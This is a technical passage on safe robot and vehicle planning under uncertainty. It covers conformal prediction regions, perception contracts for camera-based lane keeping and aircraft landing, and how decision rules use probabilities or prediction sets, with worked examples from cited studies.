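The argument uses only the order of the errors, so their distribution can have any shape. In the wall example, a 0.25% risk required a margin of 2.81 standard deviations for Gaussian errors and almost 20 under Cantelli's inequality. With enough calibration data, the conformal margin is close to 2.81 standard deviations if the errors are Gaussian, and larger if they have a heavier tail.

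The predictor can also be crude. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which concerns a robot that balances on a ball, fits a constant velocity to each obstacle's recent positions. The paper notes that this prediction is wrong whenever an obstacle turns or changes speed, but such errors also occur in the calibration data, so they enlarge the radius. A better predictor would give smaller regions with the same coverage.

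### From predicted pedestrians to a planning constraint

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2023), Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues turn these regions into constraints for model predictive control. In their first experiment, a robot must reach a goal among three simulated pedestrians in 20 steps of an eighth of a second each. They generated 4,500 pedestrian trajectories and used 2,000 to train a predictor, 2,000 to calibrate it and 500 to test it. The predictor is a social LSTM, a recurrent neural network that accounts for how nearby pedestrians affect one another's paths.

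The score for each future step is the largest of the three pedestrians' prediction errors, so one radius is valid for all three people at once. The failure budget is 5% for the whole run. Lindemann and colleagues divide it equally using the union bound, which leaves 0.25% for each step. The rank is then

p = ⌈2,001 × 0.9975⌉ = 1,996,

so the radius is the 1,996th smallest of the 2,000 errors, and only four past errors were larger. A finite radius requires (n + 1) × 0.0025 to be at least 1, which means at least 399 calibration trajectories. A run of 60 steps would need 1,199.

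The planner also needs a bound on how much an error in a pedestrian's predicted position can affect safety. Let c(x, Y) be non-negative when the robot at x is safe from the pedestrians at Y. If the robot must stay half a metre away from one pedestrian, c is the distance between them in metres minus 0.5. This function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that moving the pedestrian by some distance changes c by at most a constant L times that distance. Here L is 1, because a pedestrian who moves 10 cm changes their distance from the robot by at most 10 cm.

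For a predicted position Ŷ and a radius C, the planner requires

c(x, Ŷ) ≥ LC.

If the true position is within C of the prediction, then

c(x, Y) ≥ c(x, Ŷ) − L‖Y − Ŷ‖ ≥ LC − LC = 0,

so the robot is safe. With a radius of 0.6 m, for example, the robot would plan to stay 1.1 m from the predicted position. This is constraint tightening again, but the size of the margin comes from recorded errors.

Lindemann and colleagues have the robot replan after every step, so safety at each step depends only on the prediction made one step earlier. If the robot followed a single plan from start to end, its predictions for the last steps would be 2.5 seconds old, and their circles would be large. The run contains 20 one-step predictions, each with at most a 0.25% chance of failure, so the 5% limit still holds for the entire run.

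This proof doesn't use the circles for later steps, but they help the robot avoid situations with no safe way out. The proof assumes that the planner finds a solution at every step. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) removes this assumption by relaxing the constraints as new predictions arrive. For each future time, its planner uses the least restrictive region available so far, which ensures that it can always find another plan.

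### What the simulations showed

In the first experiment, the circles predicted at the start contained all the pedestrians at all 20 steps in 498 of the 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%. Only 95% was required, so the circles were larger than necessary. Replanning recovered some of the lost efficiency. It reduced the average value of the planner's objective, which penalized high speeds and so indirectly long routes, from 414 when planning once to 367.1, a drop of 11%.

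In the second experiment, a car drove through an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car planned twice a second for 30 seconds, or 60 steps. Lindemann and colleagues made three changes that violate the conditions of their theorem. First, because they had only 1,500 calibration trajectories, they divided the allowed 5% failure probability among 30 steps instead of 60. They therefore set the radius to the second-largest past error, when dividing among 60 steps would have required the largest. This raises the union bound on the failure probability for the whole run from 5% to 10%.

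Second, the radii for predictions a given number of steps ahead were similar throughout the run, so they used the smallest one at all times. This can make the circles too small at every other time. Third, they made the tightened constraint soft because the planner's simple car model did not quite match the simulated car.

The car violated the safety constraint in one of 100 runs. If the true rate were 5%, one or fewer violations would occur only about 4% of the time, so the modified controller probably met the target. But the proof no longer applies, so this result is due partly to the slack in the union bound.

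The constraint also applies only at the planning steps. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which uses a single score for several objects and times, notes that the coverage of its regions at the chosen times does not extend to the moments between them. With two planning steps per second, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves 0.7 m between checks.

### A 95% region can fail mostly when it matters

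The guarantee is marginal, which means it averages over everything random, including the choice of calibration trajectories. An engineer who happens to record unusually predictable pedestrians will get a radius that is too small. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) recall in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* that the coverage for a particular calibration set follows a beta distribution, which narrows as the set grows. With the minimum of 399 trajectories, there is a 14% chance that the true failure rate at a step is more than double the intended 0.25%. With 2,000 trajectories, the chance is about 3%.

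Average coverage over new cases can hide a more dangerous problem. Suppose the robot meets 1,000 pedestrians and its 95% regions contain 950 of them. Of the 1,000, 900 keep walking straight ahead and are in little danger. Only 9 of them leave their regions, so coverage for this group is 99%. The other 100 turn suddenly towards the robot's path and might be hit. Of these, 41 leave their regions, so coverage is only 59%. Overall coverage is exactly 95%, as guaranteed, but 41 of the 50 failures (82%) involve the pedestrians who turn towards the robot's path.

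An engineer would prefer conditional coverage, which means 95% coverage in each kind of situation. If the robot can recognise the situation in advance, for example by seeing a person look over their shoulder, the engineer can calibrate each group separately. Each group then needs enough data of its own, which is hard to collect if sudden turns are rare. If nothing the robot observes distinguishes the two groups, it must use the same radius for both. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual input unless the regions are uselessly large.

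Some methods try to bring coverage closer to the target across different inputs by learning which inputs go with large errors. *Posterior Conformal Prediction* (2024) groups cases by the distribution of their errors and adjusts the size of each region accordingly. In a simulation where the spread of the errors depended mainly on one of six input features, it was the only one of four methods to keep coverage near the 90% target across that feature's range. Another method, which predicted the size of the errors with a linear model, lost coverage at both ends of the range, where the true relationship was not linear.

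Even the marginal guarantee fails if the new cases come from a different source. A robot calibrated on weekday commuters may meet children leaving school, whose paths are harder to predict, and the rank formula would not reveal the change. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a diffusion model (a network that produces samples by gradually removing noise) to generate synthetic calibration data for the conditions the robot observes. They then use a robust form of conformal prediction to allow for differences between the synthetic and real data. Other methods adjust the radius while the robot is running. Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the robot doesn't change how people walk, which is doubtful when it passes close to them.

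### Getting useful coverage from smaller regions

The main reason for the 99.6% coverage in the first experiment is that the union bound treats every step as a separate chance to fail. Cleaveland and colleagues avoid it by giving each trajectory a single score,

R = max(α₁R₁, …, α_T R_T),

where R_t is the error at step t and α_t is a weight. If C is the conformal bound on this score, the radius at step t is C/α_t, and all the regions hold together with the chosen probability. At a 5% failure rate, a finite bound now requires only 19 calibration trajectories, regardless of the number of steps.

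The weights are necessary because errors grow with time. If typical errors are 0.1 m at the first step and 1 m at the last, an unweighted maximum would nearly always come from the last step, and the first circle would be as large as the last. Cleaveland and colleagues optimize the weights on a separate set of trajectories, because using the same data to choose the weights and calibrate the score would break exchangeability.

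In 100 trials with simulated pedestrians, their regions covered 95.6% of whole trajectories on average, compared with 99.5% for the union bound and a target of 95%. They used only 50 trajectories to choose the weights. The improvement was smaller for predictions of a fighter jet's altitude, which they attribute to a shorter tail in the errors, since the radius then grows less when the allowed failure rate falls. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) adopts the same trajectory score. The idea also works with replanning if the score combines the one-step errors made during a run.

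Tonkens, Sun and colleagues, in *Scalable Safe Long-Horizon Planning in Dynamic Environments*, show how much the size of the regions matters to a planner. They use a copula, a function that describes how errors at different steps occur together, to choose radii for regions that cover whole paths. They tested four planners on recorded pedestrian paths, with five people in each scene and a coverage target of 90%. Each planner followed its first plan without replanning.

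| Basis of the plan | Paths fully covered | Total area of regions | Runs with a collision | Average final distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate only | – | – | 37.7% | 0.6 m |
| The predictor's own Gaussian | 2.9% | 21.5 m² | 30.0% | 0.6 m |
| Conformal, union bound | 98.4% | 403.8 m² | 0.8% | 9.5 m |
| Conformal, copula | 92.6% | 204.2 m² | 1.1% | 5.8 m |

The predictor's own 90% regions contained fewer than 3% of the paths, so planning with them was little better than ignoring uncertainty. Both conformal planners prevented nearly all collisions, and the difference between 8 and 11 collisions over 1,000 runs could easily be chance. But they often stopped well short of the goal, and halving the area of the regions only partly solved this problem.

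The table also shows that pedestrians leaving a region seldom leads to a collision. They left the copula regions on 7.4% of paths, but the robot hit someone in only 1.1% of runs. A person who walks away from the robot faster than expected produces a large prediction error but no danger. Such cases make a circle sized by position error larger in all directions.

Shin, Ra and Yang (2026), in *From Prediction Uncertainty to Conformalized Distance Fields for Safe Motion Planning*, therefore calibrate a distance field, which gives the distance from every point in space to the nearest obstacle. They calculate a lower bound on the whole field at once, based on how much closer obstacles come than predicted. The planner can accept any path that stays safe under this bound, however many paths it examines. The calculation is manageable because a few recurring patterns describe most of the errors in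 the field. The experiments included a simulated quadrotor among up to 280 moving obstacles, where the computation needed for each step depended little on the number of obstacles.

*SCORE* (2026) notes that this approach assumes a ball-shaped robot. It studies flight in enclosed spaces, where simple convex regions waste free space around obstacles with hollows or corners. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) points out that large prediction errors do not always mean large risk. In a collision-avoidance test with a strict minimum distance, two of the comparison methods left the agent with no permitted action, while the paper's methods still found efficient manoeuvres.

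Another way to save space is unequal risk allocation, which varies the required confidence along the path. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses past prediction errors to calculate a confidence for every place and time on a grid. If a place is 1 m from the nearest predicted obstacle, and 97% of past errors for that time were no more than 1 m, its confidence is 97%. The planner then weighs confidence against travel time. A path with 19 steps at 99.9% confidence and one at 97% has a total risk of at most 4.9%, so the robot can pass through one narrow gap without exceeding a 5% limit.

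The sum still comes from the union bound, and it is valid only if the stated confidence is correct at each step. The rank argument justifies a confidence level chosen in advance, but this planner chooses the level after seeing the predictions. For instance, it might accept narrow gaps mainly in crowded scenes, where errors are larger than average.

A second planner, meant for shorter distances, steadily lowers the required confidence for steps further ahead so that distant predictions don't block every route. If the requirement fell from 99% to 80% over 50 steps, the allowed risks would add up to more than 100%, so they would not limit the total risk of the complete plan. The robot carries out only the first segment, where the requirement is strictest, then plans again. Liang and colleagues illustrate both planners with individual runs, including one in which a planner without the adaptive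 regions collides, but they report no collision rates.

### Regions for the robot's own learned dynamics

Conformal prediction can also bound errors in the robot's model of its own motion. Liang, Yang and colleagues do this for a Koopman model in *Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments Using Data-Driven Koopman Operators and Conformal Prediction* (2025). The model encodes the robot's state as a longer list of numbers that changes approximately linearly. This makes planning much faster, but the encoding introduces errors. They use the distance between the predicted and true states as the nonconformity score, and the Lipschitz argument to turn the resulting radius into a margin. To keep the calibration cases similar to real use, they collect them while the robot tracks reference paths.

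Their theorem states that if the predicted state satisfies the tightened constraint, the true state is safe with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the allowed failure rate. Marginal coverage doesn't establish this. Suppose the prediction satisfies the constraint in half of all cases, and that half includes every case where the true state lies outside a 95% prediction region. The failure rate in that half could then be as high as 10%.

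*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) tests how larger margins affect planning by varying the required coverage from 30% to 90% in simulations that included a car-like vehicle with limited steering. At higher coverage, the planner found a plan less often, but the plans it did find were much more reliable.

For some models, it is less obvious what the region should contain. *Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model*, by Sun, Jiang and colleagues, presents PlanCP, which uses a diffusion model to generate a complete trajectory. During training, PlanCP adds a high quantile of the model's errors to the loss, which penalizes large errors as well as the average error. On three maze tasks, the average score rose from 119.5 to 125.3. After training, however, PlanCP calibrates an interval for a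 trajectory's reward rather than the robot's position, so a planner can use the interval to estimate how well a plan is likely to score but not to decide how far to stay from a wall.

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model that predicts only compressed representations of images. A second network learns to convert these predictions into the future position and heading of a vehicle that has to park. The score for each of 1,000 calibration trajectories is its largest error over all future steps and coordinates, after adjusting for their different scales. For 95% coverage, the 951st smallest score sets the width of a tube around the predicted path. The system accepts the beginning of a plan only if the whole tube is safe and the vehicle could still stop safely afterwards.

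The tests covered a car, a tractor with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic scene. The complete system had no violations in 288 trials, although a system with a true violation rate of 1% would also have none about 6% of the time. It parked the tractor-trailer successfully in 82.3% of trials. Without the conformal margin, success fell to 72.9% and some runs became unsafe. Without any safety check, 34.4% of runs were unsafe. The margin matters here because a small error in the angle between tractor and trailer can move the back of the trailer a long way.

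The guarantee covers errors in predicted motion but not errors in estimates of where the obstacles are. It applies to carrying out one plan without replanning, whereas the vehicle replanned every 0.2 seconds. Kim and colleagues state that the coverage doesn't hold simultaneously for all the plans the planner examines, which for the tractor-trailer meant 3,840 candidates in each planning cycle.

This problem does not arise with pedestrians who ignore the robot. The robot's plan doesn't affect whether they stay inside their circles, so the planner can search thoroughly without making the circles less reliable. Errors in the model of the robot's own dynamics, however, depend on the actions the planner chooses. The calibration trajectories in *JEPA-Shield* came from recorded actions, so they don't reflect the planner's tendency to exploit the model's mistakes. If 5% of candidate plans have errors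 larger than the tube and the planner is more likely to choose them, the chosen plan's error will exceed the tube more than 5% of the time.

One partial remedy is to keep plans close to the training data. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which also builds conformal tubes for a learned world model, constrains predicted states to the part of the model's representation that the training data support. A more direct remedy is to calibrate on plans the planner has selected, by carrying them out in a safe setting and recording the errors. But if the new margin makes the planner choose different plans, the engineer needs to check their errors too.

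## Perception contracts: which estimation errors the controller can tolerate

A conformal region covers most errors, whether or not they would cause an accident. Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois instead start from the safety requirement and work back through the robot's dynamics and controller to find which perception errors, in which states, would still leave the whole system safe. The result is a specification called a perception contract.

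Neural networks that interpret camera images usually come without such a specification. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is hard to define a lane in terms of pixel brightness but easy to state that a car must stay in its lane. A contract turns this requirement on the car into one that engineers can test the network against.

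### A lane-keeping example

Suppose a car 1.8 m wide drives along a lane 4 m wide, so its centre must stay within 1.1 m of the centre line. Let d be the car's true position in metres to the left of the line, and d̂ the estimate from its camera. At each step the controller moves the car back by half the estimated distance, while wind may push it up to 0.1 m either way:

d′ = d − ½d̂ + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

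The safety proof relies on an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves. Here the set can be all positions within 1 m of the line. If the estimate is perfect, a car in this set will be at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 m from the line after the next step. It therefore stays in the set and never reaches 1.1 m.

If the estimate is wrong, the car stays in the set in any permitted wind as long as |d − ½d̂| ≤ 0.9, or equivalently

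2d − 1.8 ≤ d̂ ≤ 2d + 1.8.

This inequality is a perception contract. When the car is on the centre line, any estimate within 1.8 m of the truth is acceptable. When the car is 1 m to the left, the estimate must be between 0.2 and 3.8 m, so it may be up to 0.8 m too low or 2.8 m too high. Overestimates are less dangerous here because they make the car steer harder towards the centre. A single error limit for all states would have to be 0.8 m, which would rule out many harmless errors.

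The contract also depends on the controller. If the car moved back by only a fifth of the estimated distance, it could tolerate errors of up to 4.5 m on the centre line, but underestimates of only up to 0.5 m when it was 1 m to the left. A camera that is sometimes off by 0.7 m could therefore be safe with the first controller but unsafe with this one.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, give the general definition. Let x be the state, z the true value of the quantity that the perception system estimates, f the dynamics, g the controller and I the invariant. A relation C between true values and estimates is a perception contract if

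f(x, g(ẑ)) ∈ I

for every state x in I with true value z, every estimate ẑ that satisfies C(z, ẑ), and every disturbance the model allows. The proof of safety is by induction. The system starts in I, and whenever it is in I and the estimate satisfies the contract, the next state is in I too. This requires the perception system to satisfy the contract in every state the system can reach. The model must also allow for everything the real system might do.

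An invariant that is too strict can leave the controller unable to tolerate any estimation error. For example, an engineer might require the car never to move further from the centre line. Even without wind, a car 1 cm to the left could then tolerate only errors between −1 cm and 3 cm, and a car exactly on the line could tolerate none. Astorga and colleagues solve this by relaxing the rule near the target. If the car may drift up to 0.2 m from the line before the rule applies, a car on the line can tolerate errors of 0.4 m.

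### Building a contract from images

An engineer can work out the contract by hand in one dimension, but most real controllers have several variables and nonlinear dynamics. Hsieh and colleagues divide the states into a grid and fit a linear function to the network's estimates in each cell, which accounts for systematic bias. A solver then finds the invariant-breaking estimate nearest to the fitted value, and every estimate closer than this is safe. These safe regions are easy to compute and interpret, but because they are round, they exclude many harmless estimates.

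Astorga and colleagues use decision trees, which can describe more complicated shapes. Their program starts with pairs of true values and estimates that preserve the invariant, and fits a tree that accepts them all. A solver then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that breaks the invariant. If the solver finds one, the program adds it as a counterexample and fits a new tree. This repeats until the solver finds none.

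The method was tested on a simulated electric car with LaneNet, a neural network that detects lane markings. The tests used 24,144 images of three types of road in two lighting conditions, and divided the car's positions and headings into 40 regions. In 18 regions, at least one of the network's estimates broke the strict rule that the car must keep getting closer to the ideal position and heading. Relaxing the rule near the ideal reduced this number to 10. Some of the failures occurred when the car was near the edge of its lane and pointed outwards. No contract can make the system safe there, because the network makes errors that the controller can't handle.

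With the relaxed rule and speeds of 2.5 to 3 m/s, the program found a contract for all 40 regions. At a constant 2.8 m/s, with the same kind of tree, it found one for only 33. In some cases, the solver returned only false counterexamples, caused by rounding and approximation. Astorga and colleagues accepted the contracts in these cases but acknowledge that they had not fully proved them safe.

One of their contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre line and pointing slightly towards it. The tree adds the error in position, in metres, to the error in heading, in radians. Positive errors make the car appear further right, or pointed further right, than it is. If the sum is below 0.163, the errors are acceptable as long as the heading error is less than 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees. Sums from 0.163 to 0.415 are acceptable only under a further condition, and larger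 sums are unacceptable. The contract sets no limit on negative errors, which make the car steer back towards the centre. This asymmetry is stronger than the one in the one-dimensional example.

Next, Astorga and colleagues checked the contracts on estimates from 800 new simulated drives. In regions where all the training estimates had been safe, the contracts correctly identified whether an estimate preserved the relaxed invariant 99.9% of the time. They were less reliable in regions where some training estimates had been unsafe, with an accuracy of about 80% or 89%, depending on the type of tree.

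Testing against a contract can reveal perception errors that don't show up in a successful drive. In one image, LaneNet detected two lanes on a three-lane road, so the controller didn't steer right when it should have. This didn't break the invariant at low speed but would have at higher speeds. The error violates the contract, so testing against the contract catches it even though the car stayed within the invariant.

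### Finding the conditions in which a system can operate

A controller may tolerate the errors a camera makes at noon but not those it makes at dusk. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) presents an algorithm that searches for conditions in which the safety proof succeeds. Its contracts give, for each true state, a set of estimates the perception system might produce. The real estimates must stay inside this set, which the paper calls conformance. The system must also remain safe whichever estimate in the set the controller receives, which the paper calls correctness. A larger set makes conformance easier but correctness harder.

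The algorithm begins with a wide range of conditions and fits the sets to sampled estimates. It then calculates every state the system could reach if its estimates came from these sets. If some of these states are unsafe, the algorithm splits the starting states into smaller groups, drops the conditions that produce the worst estimates, and tries again. If every state the system could reach at some moment is unsafe, it reports a counterexample.

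The paper applies this to a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a corridor that narrows towards the runway. The simulations vary the ambient brightness and the sun's angle.

After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a set of lighting conditions for which the calculated paths stayed in the corridor. The aircraft never left the corridor in 30 simulated landings under these conditions, but it left in 8 of 10 landings under the excluded conditions. Some of the excluded conditions had nearly normal brightness, but glare from the sun hid the key points. In dimmer light, sun at the same angle made the runway easier to see. An engineer who tested brightness and sun angle separately could easily have missed this interaction. With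 a wider range of starting heights, 100 to 140 m instead of 118 to 122 m, the algorithm found a group of starting positions and lighting conditions from which all 30 simulated landings failed.

The proof assumes that every estimate stays inside its set, but the algorithm aimed for only 90% and achieved 92.4% on its samples. In the 30 safe landings, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates were inside. An average of about 14 estimates per landing fell outside, and the proof does not strictly cover a landing with even one. The landings probably succeeded because later estimates let the controller correct its mistakes.

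Closing this gap would take much more data. If a landing uses 1,000 estimates and the chance of any miss must be at most 5%, the union bound requires a miss rate of at most 0.005% per estimate. To show this with 99.9% confidence, an engineer would need about 138,000 independent samples with no misses. The landings are only weak evidence, because 30 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence.

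An invariant can keep an aircraft within a corridor but doesn't ensure that it approaches the correct path. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adds this requirement with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its target and must decrease until the system gets there.

For example, suppose the car moves sideways at a rate of −kd̂, where k is positive and the estimate d̂ equals d + e. If V = ½d², then V changes at the rate

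−kd(d + e),

which is negative whenever the error e is smaller in size than d. With a camera that may be 0.3 m off, the car will therefore approach the centre line until it is about 0.3 m away, but the proof does not guarantee that it will get any closer. The target has to be at least as wide as the remaining error.

Li and colleagues apply this idea to landing, where the target is to be less than 3.6 m from the reference path. The algorithm divides the states into a fine grid and calculates an upper bound on how fast V changes in each cell. If V might not decrease outside the target, the algorithm narrows the range of conditions and fits a new contract. Li and colleagues used simulated images and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with different levels of brightness and snow. For both kinds of images, the algorithm found conditions in which it could show that the aircraft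 converges to the target.

Engineers call such a set of conditions an operating design domain. Here the domain had an irregular shape, so a simple rule such as "land only when brightness is above 0.6" could permit unsafe conditions or exclude safe ones. As in the earlier landing study, however, Li and colleagues estimate conformance from samples, so the guarantee of convergence depends on estimates, some of which they have not checked.

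### Using the estimate at run time

An engineer can check a perception contract only by comparing estimates with the truth, which is possible in a simulator or on a track with special sensors. On an ordinary road, the controller has only the estimate. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) therefore introduces inverse perception contracts, which map an estimate to a set that probably contains the truth. If a camera is never more than 0.3 m off and estimates that the car is 0.6 m left of the centre line, the car is between 0.3 and 0.9 m left of it. Such a set is similar to a conformal region, and it improves safety only if the controller takes it into account.

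Sun and colleagues train a neural network to output an ellipsoid for each estimate. The training penalizes ellipsoids that don't contain the true value. It also penalizes large ones, since an ellipsoid that covered the whole room would always be correct but useless. The team tested the network on a real quadcopter, which had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors inside a 10 by 10 by 5 cm box. If the ellipsoid fit in the box, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise it flew to the near side of the ellipsoid and measured again.

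The quadcopter landed safely in all 10 trials. When it followed the same procedure but treated each estimate as almost exact, it landed safely in only one. The quadcopter used the size of the ellipsoid to decide when to gather more information, which a certainty-equivalent controller never does.

The network was much less reliable when the camera changed. Most of the error came from a time lag between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter's position. With the lag used in training, the ellipsoids missed the true value 0.19% of the time. When Sun and colleagues increased the lag by enlarging the camera's image buffer from one image to five, the miss rate rose to 11.05%. They also prove an upper bound on the miss rate, but it grows with the square root of the number of network parameters divided by the number of training samples. With more than 9,000 parameters and 5,000 samples,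 the bound is probably too loose to be useful here, so the practical evidence comes from the tests.

Miao (2024) and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* use a similar idea to correct a car's perception while it drives. A neural network produces a set of states that might have led to the current estimate. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one, for example the state with the shortest distance to the car ahead.

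This is safe if the set contains the true state, and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition makes sense for the distance to another car, because braking that is hard enough for a gap of 10 m is also hard enough for 20 m. It is more doubtful for lane position, because if the set includes positions near both edges, steering away from one could take the car over the other.

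The experiments simulated cruise control in 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers. The car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from another vehicle. It was safe in all 54 scenarios with perfect perception, but with real perception networks it was safe only in the 9 with clear weather and crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction kept it safe in 33 of those 45 (73%) and in all 9 clear-weather scenarios. On average, the correction increased the time needed to finish a corrected scenario by only 2.8%.

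In the 12 remaining failures, the set did not always contain the true state. On data from outside its training set, the network's sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Success also depended heavily on the controller, although the perception networks and the correction were the same. The correction succeeded in all 15 unsafe scenarios with a simple geometric steering rule, in 12 of 15 with the Stanley controller, which combines errors in position and heading, and in only 6 of 15 with a controller that steers towards a point further along the road. The overall success rate of 73% is therefore a poor guide to how well the correction would work in another car.

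Engineers can also design the controller for the expected errors from the start. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) does this for systems with complex sensors, such as cameras, but well-understood linear dynamics. It combines learned perception with a robust controller and proves that the system still works under adversarial noise, the most harmful errors within a given limit. In the lane-keeping example, an engineer who knew that the camera could be off by 0.7 m in either direction would choose the controller that corrects half the estimated distance rather than a fifth.

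Robust design is attractive when the engineer can choose the controller and a linear model is good enough. An engineer can use a perception contract to analyse an existing controller, including one with nonlinear dynamics, and to find the states where its perception needs to improve.

### What is proved and what is only tested

Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Mitra's team has proved the safety of lane tracking for cars and landing systems for aircraft. These proofs guarantee safety if the systems' perception meets the contract and the model of their dynamics is correct. Nobody can prove that the perception will meet the contract, because there is no mathematical description of every image the camera might record.

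The landing study describes the environment with two numbers, brightness and sun angle. A similar analysis by the same team covers fog and rain, but a real runway may also have worn markings, puddles or a vehicle parked on it. If a condition is missing from the samples, the contract provides no evidence about it. The measured conformance is also an average, like the coverage of a conformal region, so an estimator that fails in low sun could pass a test in which low sun is rare.

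The model of the dynamics can be wrong as well. Suppose the wind in the lane-keeping example can push the car by up to 0.3 m, but the engineer assumed at most 0.1 m. If the car is 1 m left of the line, an estimate of 0.2 m satisfies the contract. But the controller then moves the car back by only 0.1 m, so a strong gust could push it to 1.2 m, outside the lane. Engineers can allow for larger disturbances, but the contract then permits smaller errors. Allowing for gusts of 0.3 m reduces the tolerable underestimate at 1 m from 0.8 m to 0.4 m.

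Systems with more variables are harder to analyse. Hsieh and colleagues used up to 160 grid cells for two variables, with at least 300 images per cell. With ten divisions per variable, two variables need 100 cells, but six need a million cells and at least 300 million images. The landing methods avoid part of this problem by fitting functions to the estimates instead of treating each cell separately, but they still have to calculate what the system might do across many states.

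*Refining Perception Contracts* also analyses a racing drone with 12 state variables, in a simulator built from images of a real laboratory. This analysis required lowering the conformance target to 70% and considering only a very small range of starting positions. The drone stayed on course in all 20 simulated flights within the fog and light conditions that the algorithm classified as safe, and failed in 19 of 20 outside them. The algorithm therefore separated safe conditions from dangerous ones well, but almost three in ten of the sampled estimates still fell outside the contract.

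The drone's estimator also uses earlier images, so the same position can lead to different estimates depending on how the drone got there. A contract based only on the current state can't represent this. To work around this, the paper samples along the planned route, which makes the contract less reliable if the drone takes a different one. Astorga and colleagues leave the extension to sequences of images for future work.

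## Which description of uncertainty a decision needs

PILCO describes uncertainty with a probability distribution, while conformal prediction gives only a region and doesn't indicate which points inside it are most likely. Simeone (2026) argues in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that the right description depends on the agent's objective and on what it already knows. An agent needs probabilities to get the best average result, but a well-chosen set of possible outcomes is enough to choose an action whose result it can count on 95% of the time. A third approach does not describe uncertainty and instead adjusts the agent's decisions until the losses are low enough.

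### Probabilities for the best average result

An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the action whose outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. The invoice agent needed calibrated probabilities to do this. With more than two outcomes, a forecaster is calibrated if, across all the cases where it gives the same list of probabilities, the outcomes occur with those frequencies. The agent can then act as if each forecast were true, and no other rule based only on the forecasts has a higher expected utility.

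This holds because, among all cases with the same forecast, each action's average utility equals the utility the agent calculates from the forecast. The action with the highest calculated utility is therefore best for that group, and choosing this way in every group gives the highest overall average.

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, note that the data needed to fully calibrate an existing forecaster without making it less accurate grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. They show that a much weaker condition, decision calibration, can be enough. It requires forecasts to be right on average among the cases where they lead to the same action. The invoice agent could be overconfident about some of the invoices it pays and underconfident about others, as long as these errors cancel out.

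Under this condition, acting on the forecast is the best rule in the worst case. Because the errors cancel within each action, the agent earns exactly the average it calculated, whatever the remaining errors are. No other rule can guarantee more, because none would earn more if the forecasts were perfect. If the forecasts don't meet even this condition, the paper's rule first adjusts them in a pessimistic direction. On two datasets, a rule of this kind did better than trusting the forecasts when conditions changed in ways the guarantee allowed for, and only slightly worse when they didn't change.

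### A set for a result the agent can count on

Some agents care less about the average than about what they can rely on. Value at risk is the highest utility level that an action reaches with at least a chosen probability. If α is the allowed failure probability, the value at risk of action a is the largest ν for which

Pr(u(a, Y) ≥ ν) ≥ 1 − α,

where Y is the unknown outcome and u(a, Y) is the utility.

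*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that prediction sets contain all the information an agent needs for this objective. The agent uses the max-min rule, picking the action whose worst outcome in the set is best.

They test the method on chest X-rays, with the following utilities for each combination of condition and action:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
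|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose a calibrated model gives a patient probabilities of 60% for normal, 30% for COVID-19, 7% for pneumonia and 3% for lung opacity. Doing nothing has the highest expected utility, 6.03, compared with 5.59 for more tests. But a 95% prediction set has to include the first three diagnoses. Across those three, the lowest utility is 0 for doing nothing, 2 for antibiotics or quarantine, and 4 for more tests. An agent following the max-min rule, which maximizes the lowest utility, would therefore order more tests.

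This rule works because the true outcome is in the set with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it is, the agent gets at least the utility of the worst outcome in the set, so the agent is guaranteed at least that utility with probability at least 1 − α.

Second, an agent loses nothing by using a set. Suppose some other method picks an action a(x) for each case x and guarantees a utility of at least ν(x) with probability at least 1 − α. Let the prediction set contain every outcome for which a(x) gives at least ν(x). This set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, so the max-min rule on it also guarantees at least ν(x) with that probability. The max-min rule with a suitable set can therefore match the best possible method. But the agent must consider its utilities when choosing the set, and the most likely outcomes may not form the best set.

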